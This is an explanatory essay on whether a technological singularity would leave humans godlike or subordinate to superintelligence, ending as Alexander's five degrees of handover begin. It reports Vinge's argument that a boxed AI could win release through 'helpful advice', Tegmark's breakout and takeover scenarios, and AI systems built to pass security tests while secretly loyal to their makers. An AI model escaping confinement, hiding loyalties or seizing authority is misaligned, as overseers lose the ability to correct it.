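# Would a technological singularity make humans godlike or subordinate to a superintelligence?

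## What the singularity is and what the two outcomes are

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machines improve themselves so fast that people can no longer predict human affairs or run them as before. The idea dates from the middle of the twentieth century and rests on the prospect of superintelligence, a system or group of systems that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all mental tasks. Nobody has built one yet. Writers who expect a singularity tend to predict one of two outcomes. In the first, humans gain nearly unlimited powers, perhaps as minds running in computers. In the second, they live under a superintelligent system that has the final say and may treat them very well. Both could happen in the same world, because the first is mostly about how people would live and the second is about who would be in charge.

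### Good's intelligence explosion

Most later accounts build on an argument by the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), a lecture for IBM, he reasoned that once people have designed a good enough machine, they can have it design a better one, and an "explosion" will follow. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody would need to work any more. Whether this ended in utopia or in the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem. Good thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

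Six years later, Good (1965) claimed in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined this as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines would be better designers still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. People would never need to invent anything else after the first ultraintelligent machine, so long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

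Good's proviso relies on the machine itself to tell people how to control it, and it covers only the first machine. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, on principles he declined to guess at, so the later machines would have to stay docile through a long series of designs that no person had made. Docility is also a different requirement from the one in the 1959 lecture. A machine with the aim of serving human beings might give them excellent lives but prevent them from switching it off if that would leave them worse off, whereas a docile machine would let them switch it off anyway.

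Good's steps do not settle how fast the process would run, or whether it would run away at all. The physicist Max Tegmark (2017), in *Life 3.0*, explains what this depends on with two terms from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Optimization power is the amount of good-quality effort that goes into making AI smarter. Recalcitrance is the difficulty of making further progress. Roughly, if *I* is the machine's intelligence, *P* the optimization power and *R* the recalcitrance, then

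rate of improvement = d*I*/d*t* = *P*/*R*.

While people do the research, *P* depends little on *I*. Once the machine does most of the research on itself, *P* grows with *I*. If *R* stays constant, the rate of improvement is then proportional to the machine's intelligence, and *I* doubles at regular intervals, as in population explosions and nuclear chain reactions. If *R* instead rises in step with *I*, the two effects cancel out and the machine improves at a steady pace, with no explosion. Tegmark leaves both possibilities open, noting that Bostrom has arguments for the difficulty either rising or falling beyond human level.

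The doubling time affects who ends up in charge. Tegmark points out that the explosion could be very quick if the machine needs better software, which can take minutes or hours to write, or fairly slow if it needs better hardware, which can take months or years to build. If the doublings take hours or days, whoever or whatever controls the first such machine may dominate the world before anyone can copy it. If they take decades, competitors have time to catch up, and several powers (human, machine or mixed) may balance one another.

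### Vinge's singularity, and the two kinds of superhuman

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge connected Good's intelligence explosion with the word "singularity". He traced the word to John von Neumann, who had used it in conversation for a point beyond which accelerating technology would mean human affairs could not continue as we know them. Von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary progress, whereas Vinge meant the creation of minds greater than human ones, after which the models people use to think about the future would stop working.

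Vinge expected such a break because of an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt little faster than natural selection, which tests possibilities in the world itself. Humans can test possibilities in their heads, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations at far higher speeds would leave humans as far behind as humans have left the other animals. Vinge did not think governments could prevent this. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids one only ensures that somebody else gets it first.

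Vinge also thought that Good had not followed his own argument to its most disturbing consequence. Such a machine, Vinge wrote, would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He thought that locking it up would not work. If a captive thinks a million times faster than its captors, a year of its thinking takes about half a minute of their time, and within a few of its own years it could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set it free. The captors could ignore all its advice, but then they would have had little reason to build it. Vinge thought built-in rules would also fail, because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and human competition would favour the rivals. This second argument depends on the assumption that the competitors cannot agree to hold back.

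Vinge listed four ways to reach superhuman intelligence. Computers might "wake up", or large networks might do so together with their users. Interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that the users count as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain. He called the work on networks and interfaces intelligence amplification, and contrasted it with building an AI.

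A purely artificial superintelligence would be superior to all humans, whereas amplifying human intelligence would make some people superior to the rest. Vinge thought amplification was very likely the easier route, since it builds on minds that already work. He had hoped to show that it was also safer, but ended up unconvinced. One reader of his draft pointed out that amplified individuals would form a rather sinister elite. Vinge added that humans have evolved to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an amplified human one.

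Even Vinge's best case leaves people divided. Some would become their own successors and live about as long as the universe allowed. Those who chose to stay as they were would be treated benignly, perhaps even given "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves", though they would not really be masters. It is unclear how far the successors would still be the people they started as. Vinge thought that a mind that never grew would look like a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, and that one that grew enough might have little fellow-feeling left for its original self.

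### Two outcomes and two questions

A *digital paradise* is a world, usually virtual, in which people have abundance, very long lives and almost complete power over their surroundings and themselves. People there would be godlike in that they could have, make or become nearly anything they liked. Some futurists, including Ray Kurzweil, expect people to reach this state by merging with machines.

*Subordination* means that a superintelligence can overrule people on any matter and they cannot remove or correct it, however well it treats them. A superintelligence might go a century without overruling anybody, and people would still be subordinate if they had no way of stopping it. But an AI system that runs the hospitals and the power grid does not make people subordinate as long as they can switch it off or replace it.

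Under these definitions, humans could be both godlike and subordinate. Someone might reshape a virtual world at will for ten thousand years, on computers that a superintelligence maintains and could shut down. That person would have enormous power within the virtual world but no say over the computers running it. Keeping the final say also wouldn't guarantee that people live well, since they can misgovern themselves.

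Other writers have also separated welfare from control. In 1951, Alan Turing imagined that people might keep thinking machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but said that even if they kept control this way, the species should "feel greatly humbled" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). The historian Michael Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, first asks whether a gradual rise of superintelligent machines would produce a global hegemon, and then whether that hegemon would be malevolent or benevolent. Globaia's *How It Could Go*, a set of online charts, plots 34 imagined AI futures by how much control humans keep and how well they fare. Most of them involve surrendering control, but because somebody chose and placed the futures, this is evidence of what people have imagined rather than of what is likely.

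### Tegmark's twelve scenarios

The best-known collection of such futures is in *Life 3.0*. Tegmark describes twelve scenarios for the period after the race to build human-level AI, including some in which nobody ever builds a superintelligence. Sorted by the two questions, they fall roughly like this:

| Who has the final say | People live well | Mixed, or depends on human choices | People live badly or narrowly |
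|---|---|---|---|
| Some or all humans | Egalitarian utopia | Enslaved god | 1984; Reversion |
| One or more superintelligences | Benevolent dictator; Protector god | Libertarian utopia; Gatekeeper | Zookeeper |
| No humans, because they die out | Descendants (until the last generation) | | Conquerors; Self-destruction |

Several of the placements are debatable. In the *libertarian utopia*, humans, cyborgs, uploaded minds and superintelligent machines live side by side under property rights. They arguably do not share rule, because Tegmark specifies that no other entity can challenge the superintelligent AIs and that the property rights exist because those AIs have agreed to them. He sees no obvious reason why the AIs should go on respecting the property of people they do not need. The *gatekeeper* is a superintelligence whose only goal is to prevent anyone from creating another one. It otherwise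 leaves people alone, even if they cause great suffering or go extinct. Tegmark describes humans as remaining in charge in this scenario. They would run everything except the creation of another superintelligence, but they could not remove the gatekeeper, and it would stay out of their other affairs only because its goal does not require it to interfere.

Humans can stay in control and still live badly, as in the *1984* and *reversion* scenarios. In *1984*, a worldwide surveillance state bans certain kinds of AI research. Humans built the system, but no individual can change its rules. In *reversion*, the survivors of an engineered pandemic return to early medieval farming.

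The three scenarios most useful for this question are the benevolent dictator, the protector god and the zookeeper. People do not keep final control in any of them, but the scenarios differ in which human needs the superintelligence meets and how free people feel.

Under the *benevolent dictator*, everybody knows that an AI runs the world. It has abolished poverty and disease, and its definition of human flourishing is subtle enough that most people find their lives fulfilling. It also makes everyone wear a device that can monitor, sedate or kill them. People choose among sectors devoted to learning, art, religion, wilderness or pleasure. Each sector has local rules, and the AI enforces universal rules against harming others, making weapons or building a rival superintelligence. Some people would like more say in their society, but they keep quiet because challenging the AI would be suicidal.

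The *protector god* secretly steers events through small interventions that people put down to luck, and hides so well that many doubt it exists. People therefore feel that they control their own destiny. But to avoid revealing itself, the system lets some preventable suffering happen, and people get only the technology they can reinvent and understand with its hints. They feel freer than the dictator's subjects but have no more power to remove their ruler. The *zookeeper* keeps some humans around much as people keep pandas. It provides food, safety and enough variety to make its humans interesting to watch, and they feel like zoo animals. Tegmark matches the three to the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, with the zookeeper at the bottom, the dictator in the middle and the protector god, which caters to meaning and purpose, at the top.

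In the dictator's virtual sector, people explore virtual worlds through neural implants while the AI keeps their bodies fed, exercised and clean. This is close to a digital paradise, but it exists only with the permission of an AI that nobody can overrule. Tegmark says this world could result if developers deliberately cede control to the AI after working out how to make it want human society to flourish.

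In the *enslaved god* scenario, humans confine a superintelligence and use it to produce wealth and technology. This puts humans above the machine, but only those who control it have that power. They could use it to end disease and poverty or to set up a brutally repressive regime in which others treat them as gods. For everyone else, a human ruler might be no better than a machine. Tegmark adds that cautious controllers could use only the inventions they understood well enough to build themselves, so people would have less advanced technology than under a free superintelligence. The arrangement also might not last, because the machine might break out or the controllers' aims might change for the worse within a few generations. He considers good governance over such a span an unsolved problem and observes that most organizations fall apart within years or decades.

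In the table's bottom row, humanity dies out, which is a third outcome besides paradise and subordination. This report's question assumes that humanity survives, which is not certain. Globaia cites a 2022 forecasting tournament in which AI experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) put it at 0.38%.

### How near self-improvement is, and why some doubt it

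An intelligence explosion can begin only once a machine can do AI research more cheaply than people can. Tegmark gives the example of an AI that produces an hour of human-level work for $1 million in computing costs. Its developers would go on paying humans to improve it. Once the cost falls far below a programmer's wage, they can use the AI instead, and its work lowers the cost further.

The AI laboratories now measure how much of their research AI systems lead. A rising share would not by itself amount to an explosion, because AI systems could lead much of the work while progress went on at nearly the old pace, for instance if experiments took as long as before or new chips still took years to make. Good's argument is about the pace. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in a system card of September 2026 (the safety document for a model) that it had found no sustained doubling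 of progress due to AI. By that account, which is the company's assessment of itself and does not rule out a smaller speed-up, a run of doublings, each feeding the next, had not started.

Forecasts of when it might start have a mixed record. Good thought it more likely than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but they did not. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and that period has not ended. About half of the AI experts at a conference Tegmark helped organize guessed that human-level AI would exist by 2055. At a follow-up two years later, the date was 2047. According to Bess, most researchers are confident that superintelligence is possible eventually, with estimates ranging from a few decades to a couple of centuries, while some believe humans will never be able to build it.

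Vinge mentioned the doubts of the philosopher John Searle, who held that running a program is not enough for understanding, and the physicist Roger Penrose, who held that human thought goes beyond what any computation can do. Searle's objection would not rule out an intelligence explosion even if it is correct, because Good's definition requires only that the machine outperform people, not that it understand anything. Penrose's objection would rule one out if designing better machines required the kind of thought that computation cannot do.

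Hardware limits might also prevent a singularity. Vinge reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop expected computers to match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, which could mean that the computers of the time were ten billion times less powerful than the brain. In that case, Vinge thought, hardware progress might level off in the early 2000s because engineers would fail to automate increasingly complex chip design. That date has passed, but progress could still level off later if further improvements become too difficult for automation to handle. People would then have very powerful computers, but neither of the two outcomes would occur. Vinge expected people to see this as a golden age, and expected it to be the end of progress as well.

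## The case that humans would gain godlike powers

Most writers who expect humans to become godlike rely on some version of the same argument:

1. Superintelligence would bring technology close to its physical limits.
2. Technology that advanced would remove scarcity, ageing and most other constraints on people's bodies and minds.
3. People would either direct the superintelligence or merge with it.
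4. So people would gain powers that earlier generations ascribed to gods.

The argument depends most on the premise that people could direct a superintelligence or merge with it. The two premises before it describe what would become possible, and a superintelligence could do all of it whether or not people had any say. Getting whatever they asked for wouldn't be enough to make people godlike either, because a superintelligence that nobody could direct might still grant every wish.

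Among the optimists, Nick Bostrom assumes this premise, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman present it as something people still have to make true, and Ray Kurzweil argues for it.

### Bostrom's solved world

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what people would do with their lives if the development of superintelligence went well. The powers he has in mind depend on *technological maturity*, which *New Book Summary*, an online summary of the book, describes as a state in which people's control over nature is close to the maximum possible. People in that state still could not travel faster than light, but they could do almost anything that physics allows.

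Bostrom calls a world "solved" when, roughly, machines do every practical task better than people, so that nothing depends on human effort any more. He calls it "plastic" when people can reshape it, and themselves, at will. The power to change one's own mind and body at will is what he calls *autopotency*. The writer Calum Chace describes it more narrowly, as the ability to modify one's own mental states. A billionaire today can buy a new house or cosmetic surgery, but can't simply decide to stop fearing death or to enjoy algebra. Zeus couldn't do that either, so in this respect autopotent people would be more powerful than the gods of Greek myth.

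Reviews of the book give a more concrete idea of these powers. The examples about exercise and learning below are Bostrom's own, as Matthew Hammerton (2024), in a review of *Deep Utopia*, reports them. The rest come from Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, a blog post whose author made some of them up to illustrate the book. At technological maturity, a person might be able to:

- get a palace of five hundred storeys, with a thousand servants, by asking tiny robots to make it
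- be twenty feet tall and never die
- stay fit without exercising, because the robots condition the body during sleep
- learn a skill without studying, because an AI edits the knowledge into the brain
- walk through a wood at sunrise while feeling a chosen blend of parental joy, scientific excitement and religious ecstasy
- gain the taste to appreciate art as far beyond today's humans as Shakespeare is beyond a frog
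- give some of this up for a while, by forgetting an unwelcome truth, lowering one's own intelligence or living a whole life as Napoleon with little memory of having been anyone else.

Some wishes that physics allows would still be out of reach because they conflict with other people's wishes. In *The path to utopia* (2024), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview, Bostrom gave the example of two billionaires who both want the biggest yacht in the world. Economic growth can't satisfy them both. The same is true of people who want to win the same contest or have the same beach to themselves. Somebody has to decide which conflicting wishes to grant, and they have the final say if nobody can overrule them.

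Bostrom assumes that people have already dealt with this. His description of the book begins its hopeful scenario with "Suppose that we develop superintelligence safely, govern it well". Developing it safely includes solving *alignment*, which here means getting an AI system to reliably pursue what people want or what is good for them. Governing it well means keeping both the system and its owners in check. Hammerton also describes the book as assuming that humans have met the technological, moral and political challenges of advanced AI. In the podcast, the host proposed assuming that AI was still under reasonable human control, and Bostrom answered on that basis.

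Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* is about whether life would still have a point if nobody needed to do anything. To set up that question, the book assumes that people govern a superintelligence well. That is fair for its purpose, and Bostrom told his interviewer that the book "isn't trying to sell utopia". But the assumption already puts humans in charge, so the book is not evidence that they would end up there.

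Having the powers on the list wouldn't mean that humans rule, either. To illustrate the book, the Astral Codex Ten reviewer imagines a benevolent superintelligence that runs the world and has uploaded everyone into a virtual universe, where they could do everything on the list.

Another example from the same review shows why people might care who rules. Bostrom briefly suggests zones without the helpful robots, where people who want to climb Everest at real risk could do so. The reviewer asks what should happen if a climber falls into a crevasse, regrets the choice and screams for help. Even with near-total control over matter, someone would have to decide whether to send a rescue, and whether the law should allow zones where no rescue is possible. The climber's life could depend on who made the rules and whether anyone could appeal against them.

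### The smaller promises of Amodei and Altman

Amodei runs Anthropic and Altman runs OpenAI, two of the companies trying to build very powerful AI. Both have written essays about how well it could go, and both have an obvious stake in the subject. Amodei admits that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they talk about the benefits. Faster, Please!'s *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, a newsletter article sympathetic to technological growth, warns that Altman is "hardly a disinterested observer". Even so, Amodei and Altman promise much less than Bostrom imagines.

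In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei describes an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work on its own for days or weeks. Its owners could run millions of copies, each at ten to a hundred times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what it could do in its first five to ten years.

Amodei doesn't think powerful AI would transform the world in seconds or days, because progress requires more than intelligence. Cells take time to grow, however intelligent the researcher. Particle physicists have many theories but too little data to choose between them. Some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. Laws and habits slow the use of new inventions, and an aligned AI would respect many of those constraints. The laws of physics also set limits that no intelligence can overcome. Amodei expects intelligence to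 eventually overcome most of the other obstacles, so he disagrees with the stronger optimists mainly about how fast technology would approach its limits.

Amodei's best-known estimate is that biology could make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. He thinks that roughly one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of the field's progress. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or money. Many could also have been made sooner. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Amodei infers that a much larger number of brilliant researchers could make such discoveries ten times as often. He is very sceptical of getting 100 years of progress in a single year, because some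 experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

From this he predicts cures for most cancers and most mental illness, a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150 years, and what he calls biological freedom, meaning people would fully control their weight, appearance and reproduction. He thought the necessary AI could arrive as early as 2026, in which case all this might happen between about 2031 and 2036.

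The lifespan prediction is the weakest of these. Amodei points out that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to about 75, so another doubling would continue the trend. But he concedes that the earlier gains came mostly from preventing early deaths, especially in childhood, whereas further gains would require slowing ageing. He also cites drugs that extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%, and turtles that live for 200 years. These examples suggest that biology sets no fixed limit near 80, but not that anyone could double the human lifespan within a decade. He also notes that people might not know by then whether they had succeeded.

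Amodei thinks that uploading a mind into a computer is almost certainly possible in principle, but unlikely within those five to ten years. In the near future he describes, people are healthier and happier, live longer and have much more control over their bodies, but they don't live as uploaded minds.

He is much less hopeful about who would rule. He sees no strong reason to believe that AI favours democracy or peace, because it can help both sides in a conflict and is likely to make propaganda and surveillance much more effective. He proposes that a coalition of democracies gain a lead in AI and share the benefits with countries that support it. If that worked, humans would keep control, though some would have far more of it than others.

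In the long run, Amodei expects AI to become so cheap and capable that the present economy stops making sense. One possibility he raises is a capitalist economy of AI systems that would give people huge resources. The systems would decide what to reward, using a standard ultimately derived from human values. People might be enormously rich, but they would depend on the AI systems for their income and be subordinate to them unless they could change the rules or replace the systems. Amodei presents this idea as speculative, with many possible problems, and elsewhere in the essay he says that governments should not turn their economic policy over to an AI. The blogger Zvi explains in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei's later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, is about the dangers.

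Altman (2025) is vaguer and, in places, more ambitious. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he claims that the takeoff has already started but that the 2030s may not be wildly different in the most important ways, since people will still love their families and swim in lakes. He also expects intelligence and energy to become extremely abundant, because several processes reinforce themselves. AI speeds up AI research, and profits from AI pay for more data centres. If people built the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, those robots might run the mines, trucks and factories that make more robots and chips.

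Altman writes that with enough intelligence and energy "(and good governance)", "we can theoretically have anything else". This argument depends mostly on good governance, because without it the benefits might not be shared by humanity as a whole.

Altman also mentions merging with computers. He thinks brain–computer interfaces might arrive around 2035 and that some people will "plug in", while many others go on living much as before. In *Three Observations*, a post from earlier in 2025, he had suggested that within a decade everyone on earth might be able to accomplish more than the most impactful person can today. People could then make or discover far more, but they would not have as much influence over events as today's most powerful people, because everyone else would have gained as much.

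To get there, Altman proposes first solving alignment, so that AI systems act on what people collectively want over the long term, and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available without concentrating it in any person, company or country. This plan would make the premise about control true if it worked, but Altman gives little reason to expect that it will. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi objects that Altman's essay tries to persuade readers that everything will be fine, when by default it will not be. Altman does say that people need to solve the safety problems, so he and Zvi disagree mostly about how likely people are to solve them.

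### Kurzweil's merger

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil also thinks that AI would not rule people, but his reason is that he expects them to become part of it. He made this case in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and restated it with the same predicted dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

His forecasts rest on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He argues that information technology gets exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. By his figures, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power when he wrote the new book as it did in 2005, after adjusting for inflation. That is a doubling roughly every sixteen months, the rate he also gives for digital computing in general.

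The first date is 2029, when Kurzweil expects an AI to pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a human by exchanging text messages. He has predicted this since 1999 and has a bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under stricter rules than usual. Kurzweil points out that to pass, an AI would have to hide most of its ability. If it solved every mathematical problem instantly, the judges would know it was a machine. He therefore expects machines to far exceed the best humans in most fields by the time they can pass for human.

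Kurzweil expects people to connect the upper layers of the neocortex to the cloud during the 2030s. The neocortex is the outer part of the brain and handles language and abstract thought. The connection would add layers of virtual neurons, and the machine part of a person's mind would soon have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part. By 2045 people would have expanded their minds many millions of times over, which is what he means by the singularity. Kurzweil expects people to improve their own thinking fast enough to keep up with the change, whereas Vinge expected unaltered humans to fall behind.

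Kurzweil sees this as one stage in a very long history. The first four stages were the emergence of atoms, life, brains and human technology. The fifth is the merger of people with their machines. In the sixth, the merged intelligence spreads through the universe and turns ordinary matter into "computronium", matter arranged to compute as densely as physics permits. None of the other writers here describes anything closer to literal godhood.

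The argument is that AI would not rule these people because it would be part of them, and subordination requires two parties, one of which can overrule the other. Kurzweil says AI would be "an extension of ourselves" and not a competitor. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of* interprets his whole career as an attempt to correct the popular picture of AI as an external threat. But Kurzweil does not think a good outcome is certain. He writes that "our very survival is in question" if people fail to meet the challenges along the way.

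The trend in computing prices only partly supports this forecast. It suggests the extra layers will have plenty of cheap computing to run on, but they also need a safe connection to billions of living cells. The obstacles Amodei describes apply here, since researchers would have to test the implants in people and wait for the results.

The order of events is also a problem for Kurzweil's argument. He writes that "aided by superhuman AI, we will engineer brain–computer interfaces", so the superhuman AI comes first. For some years, people would rely on an AI outside their heads to design the hardware that goes inside them. Merging can't keep them in charge during that time, because it hasn't happened yet. Unless they control the AI in some other way, a system that they cannot overrule will be designing its own connection to their brains. Kurzweil's route to godlike power therefore depends on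 people first achieving the kind of control that Bostrom assumes and Altman plans for.

The merger would also do nothing for people who did not join it. Altman expects many people to go on living much as they do now. Both the superintelligence and the people who had merged would still be separate from them.

### Who would decide in a merged mind

Suppose the connection works and a person's mind begins to grow. If the machine part has *N* times the capacity of the biological part, then

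biological share of the mind = 1/(*N* + 1).

The biological part makes up about 0.1% of the whole when *N* is a thousand and about 0.0001% when *N* is a million. The machine part would also be faster. Kurzweil puts neurons at several hundred cycles per second and digital technology at several billion, which makes the machine roughly ten million times as fast. Vinge thought that people could not hold a captive that was a million times faster than they were, but here the slow and fast parts belong to the same person.

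The biological part might keep control even if it supplied only a small share of the capacity. A car's engine can deliver about a thousand times as much power as the driver's legs, but the driver still decides where to go. Similarly, the biological part might set the goals and leave the machine part to work out how to reach them. This seems plausible for simple goals. Someone who wants to visit her sister could leave the travel arrangements to her machine part and still be the one who decided to go.

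It becomes less plausible as the choices get harder. Suppose she wants to live a good life for the next thousand years. Her machine part considers a million plans, discards nearly all of them for reasons her biological part couldn't follow, and presents three. She picks one, but her machine part has already made most of the decision. She could disconnect it if she disliked the results, but after a few decades that would be like having a severe stroke, since she would lose most of her memories and abilities. She would also have to keep wanting to disconnect it even though it made up almost all of her mind.

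Some observers have therefore described the merger very differently from Kurzweil. He told an audience in 2019 that human intelligence would become part biological and part non-biological. COSM's report of the talk, *Tech Pioneer Ray Kurzweil*, added its own interpretation: "We will become apps of our smart computers." A reviewer for the Cato Institute notes that Kurzweil expects humanity to gain access to its own "source code", so that a super AI could redesign both itself and people. The reviewer thinks this may remind others of the Borg, a collective in *Star Trek* that absorbs individuals against their will.

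Kurzweil's best reply is that the test wrongly treats the biological part as the person and the machine part as a powerful stranger. He thinks of the new layers as more neocortex. The neocortex expanded late in evolution, on top of older structures that handle hunger, fear and breathing, and it now does most of the thinking that people regard as their own. When someone's neocortex restrains an urge to run away, nobody says that an alien organ has overruled the person. By the same reasoning, if a merged mind makes a decision mostly with its machine part, the person has made that decision. Gradual growth supports this reply, because each new layer would join a mind that already included the earlier ones, and there would be no particular day when somebody else took over.

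The reply is right that a decision can be one's own without happening in living cells, but it is much more convincing for new layers that start out blank than for layers that arrive as a finished AI system. Blank layers would learn from the mind they join and take on that person's memories and aims, much as a growing brain does. A finished system would bring aims from its training. Kurzweil's "virtual neurons" sound like the blank kind, while his talk of merging with AI sounds like the finished kind. The difference would be enormous at the sizes he predicts. If a company connected a million customers to copies of the same finished system, each with a thousand times the capacity of a brain, 99.9% of every customer's mind would start out identical.

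Even blank layers might produce someone the original person would barely recognize. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World*, another review of Bostrom's book, argues that anyone who lives to see a solved universe will change, and dismisses as fantasy a future in which humans rule it with their old biology and desires intact. Kurzweil would agree, and would count the changed beings as human. A reader who doesn't count them as human could accept all his forecasts and still conclude that humans will have godlike successors rather than become godlike themselves.

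The comparison with the neocortex also fails because people would not run the new layers themselves. Kurzweil puts these layers in the cloud, on computers that a company, government or AI system operates. That operator could slow down, alter or switch off nearly all of a person's mind. If the operator were a superintelligence, merged people could be subordinate to it even though every thought they had was their own.

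## The case for giving aligned AI systems authority over society

Amodei and Altman want people to stay in charge of very powerful AI, and Kurzweil wants people to merge with it. Other writers think people might do better to let it govern. They call this a *handover*, in which humans would deliberately transfer some or all governing authority to AI systems they believe to be aligned. Humans would do this because they expected to live better or more safely under AI systems than under other humans.

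Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defended the idea in *Against Against Handover* (October 2026). He considers it plausible but unproven, and warns that the topic is bound to sound like science fiction.

Alexander separates handover from *successionism*, the view that AIs should succeed humans as the rulers of Earth even if they kill people or trample on their interests. He considers successionism very bad, and more or less what AI safety researchers are trying to prevent. Some people find the idea of a successor attractive. According to *AI*, a newsletter article on the dispute (Parekh, 2026), the writer Ginevra Davis argues that humanity's purpose may be to build the superintelligence that succeeds us. Humans would be its "bootloader", the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the operating system. Tegmark's *descendants* scenario is a gentle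 version of this, since the last humans live well before they die out. A successionist could welcome that ending, but a defender of handover could not, because the only reason to hand over power was that people would benefit.

The two camps might still both recommend putting AI systems in control. They would disagree about what to do if the systems started to harm people, but by then humans might be unable to take back power.

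The scientist and writer Ruxandra Teslo estimates that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the laboratories holds some version of the handover view, as does a higher share of people in core roles inside them. This is a rough impression from conversations, formed after only a few weeks in San Francisco. Some of the people she counts are resigned rather than enthusiastic. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a man at one of the big laboratories who told her that rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not his preference. He couldn't see where else humanity would go after superintelligence, and he was more afraid that everyone would die.

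### The state as a service provider

Alexander suspects that giving AI authority over society seems repugnant because people think about government in a nationalist way, in which the state is the highest expression of a people's life and should be led by one of their own. He prefers the liberal view that the state exists to help individuals pursue their own goals, through services such as coordination, public order and redistribution. People routinely automate other services. If robots collect rubbish more safely and cleanly than humans, people will eventually let them do it. Alexander sees no reason to treat legislators differently, or presidents, who are supposed to be public servants.

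He also thinks many voters already care more about a leader's qualities than about whether the leader resembles them. White Americans who voted for Barack Obama in 2008 were presumably looking for competence, ethics and good judgement, and an AI might have more of all three than any human candidate.

These comparisons are good arguments for automating a job but weaker ones for giving up final control. A town can sack its rubbish contractor, and Obama's voters could have voted him out in 2012. A state, unlike a rubbish contractor, can also force people to accept its services. Critics who understand freedom as non-domination object to unchecked power even when it is used kindly. But someone who accepts Alexander's liberal view should still want to know which powers the AI would hold and whether anyone could take them back.

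### Why human rulers may become more dangerous

Alexander's main reason for considering handover is that powerful AI would make human rulers more dangerous:

1. Democracies survive partly because a would-be tyrant needs workers to run the economy and soldiers to enforce his orders, and enough of them believe in democracy to resist him.
2. Powerful enough AI could replace both the workers and the soldiers.
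3. Whoever commanded the AI could then seize power without anyone's support.
4. Advanced technology would let that person keep power for good, perhaps by controlling everyone else's mind.

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) make a detailed case for the third step, arguing that one person or a very small group could use advanced AI to stage a coup, even in an established democracy. The most likely culprits are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects. Today even dictators rely on soldiers and civil servants who might refuse an order, but a head of state could replace these workers with AI systems loyal only to him. The leaders of an AI project could act more covertly, for example by building autonomous military robots that pass security tests while secretly loyal to their makers. Senior officials could also keep the best AI for themselves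 and use its superhuman skill at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design to build their power until they were ready to seize control.

The chance of a coup in any given year could be small and the argument would still work. If the chance of a successful coup is *p* each year, and the years are independent, then

chance of no coup in *n* years = (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 1%, the chance of avoiding a coup falls below one half after 69 years. Over a century, it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If safeguards cut the yearly risk to 0.1%, the chance is about 90% over a century but only about 37% over a thousand years. Alexander makes the same point by saying that a dictator has to win only once, while the defenders of freedom have to win infinitely many times.

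Nobody knows the true value of *p*, and 1% is only an illustration. The assumption that the risk stays constant matters even more. Suppose it starts at 1% a year and halves every decade, because people learn from failed attempts and build better defences. The chance of never having a coup is then about 82%. So defenders of human rule have to keep reducing the risk, but they don't have to eliminate it immediately.

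Alexander doubts that they could. Giving everybody their own AI might spread economic power, but an army still has to take orders from someone. If it obeys the president, the president can stage a coup. If every order also needs the consent of the Speaker of the House and the top military chiefs, the group can stage one together. Orders could instead require the personal approval of 51% of voters, each with a private cryptographic key, but Alexander thinks nobody is likely to implement that. Parekh would prefer billions of AIs working for eight billion people to one or two AIs running everything, but that doesn't settle who commands the army.

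Davidson and colleagues propose several less drastic safeguards. They say AI projects should enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several other parties. Governments should oversee those projects more closely, adopt principles for their own use of advanced AI and buy critical systems from more than one independent provider. A conspirator would then have to get past several organizations rather than one. These measures would lower *p* without giving any AI final authority, and Alexander's argument works only if they eventually fail.

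### Five degrees of handover

Alexander describes five possible handovers, from weakest to strongest.

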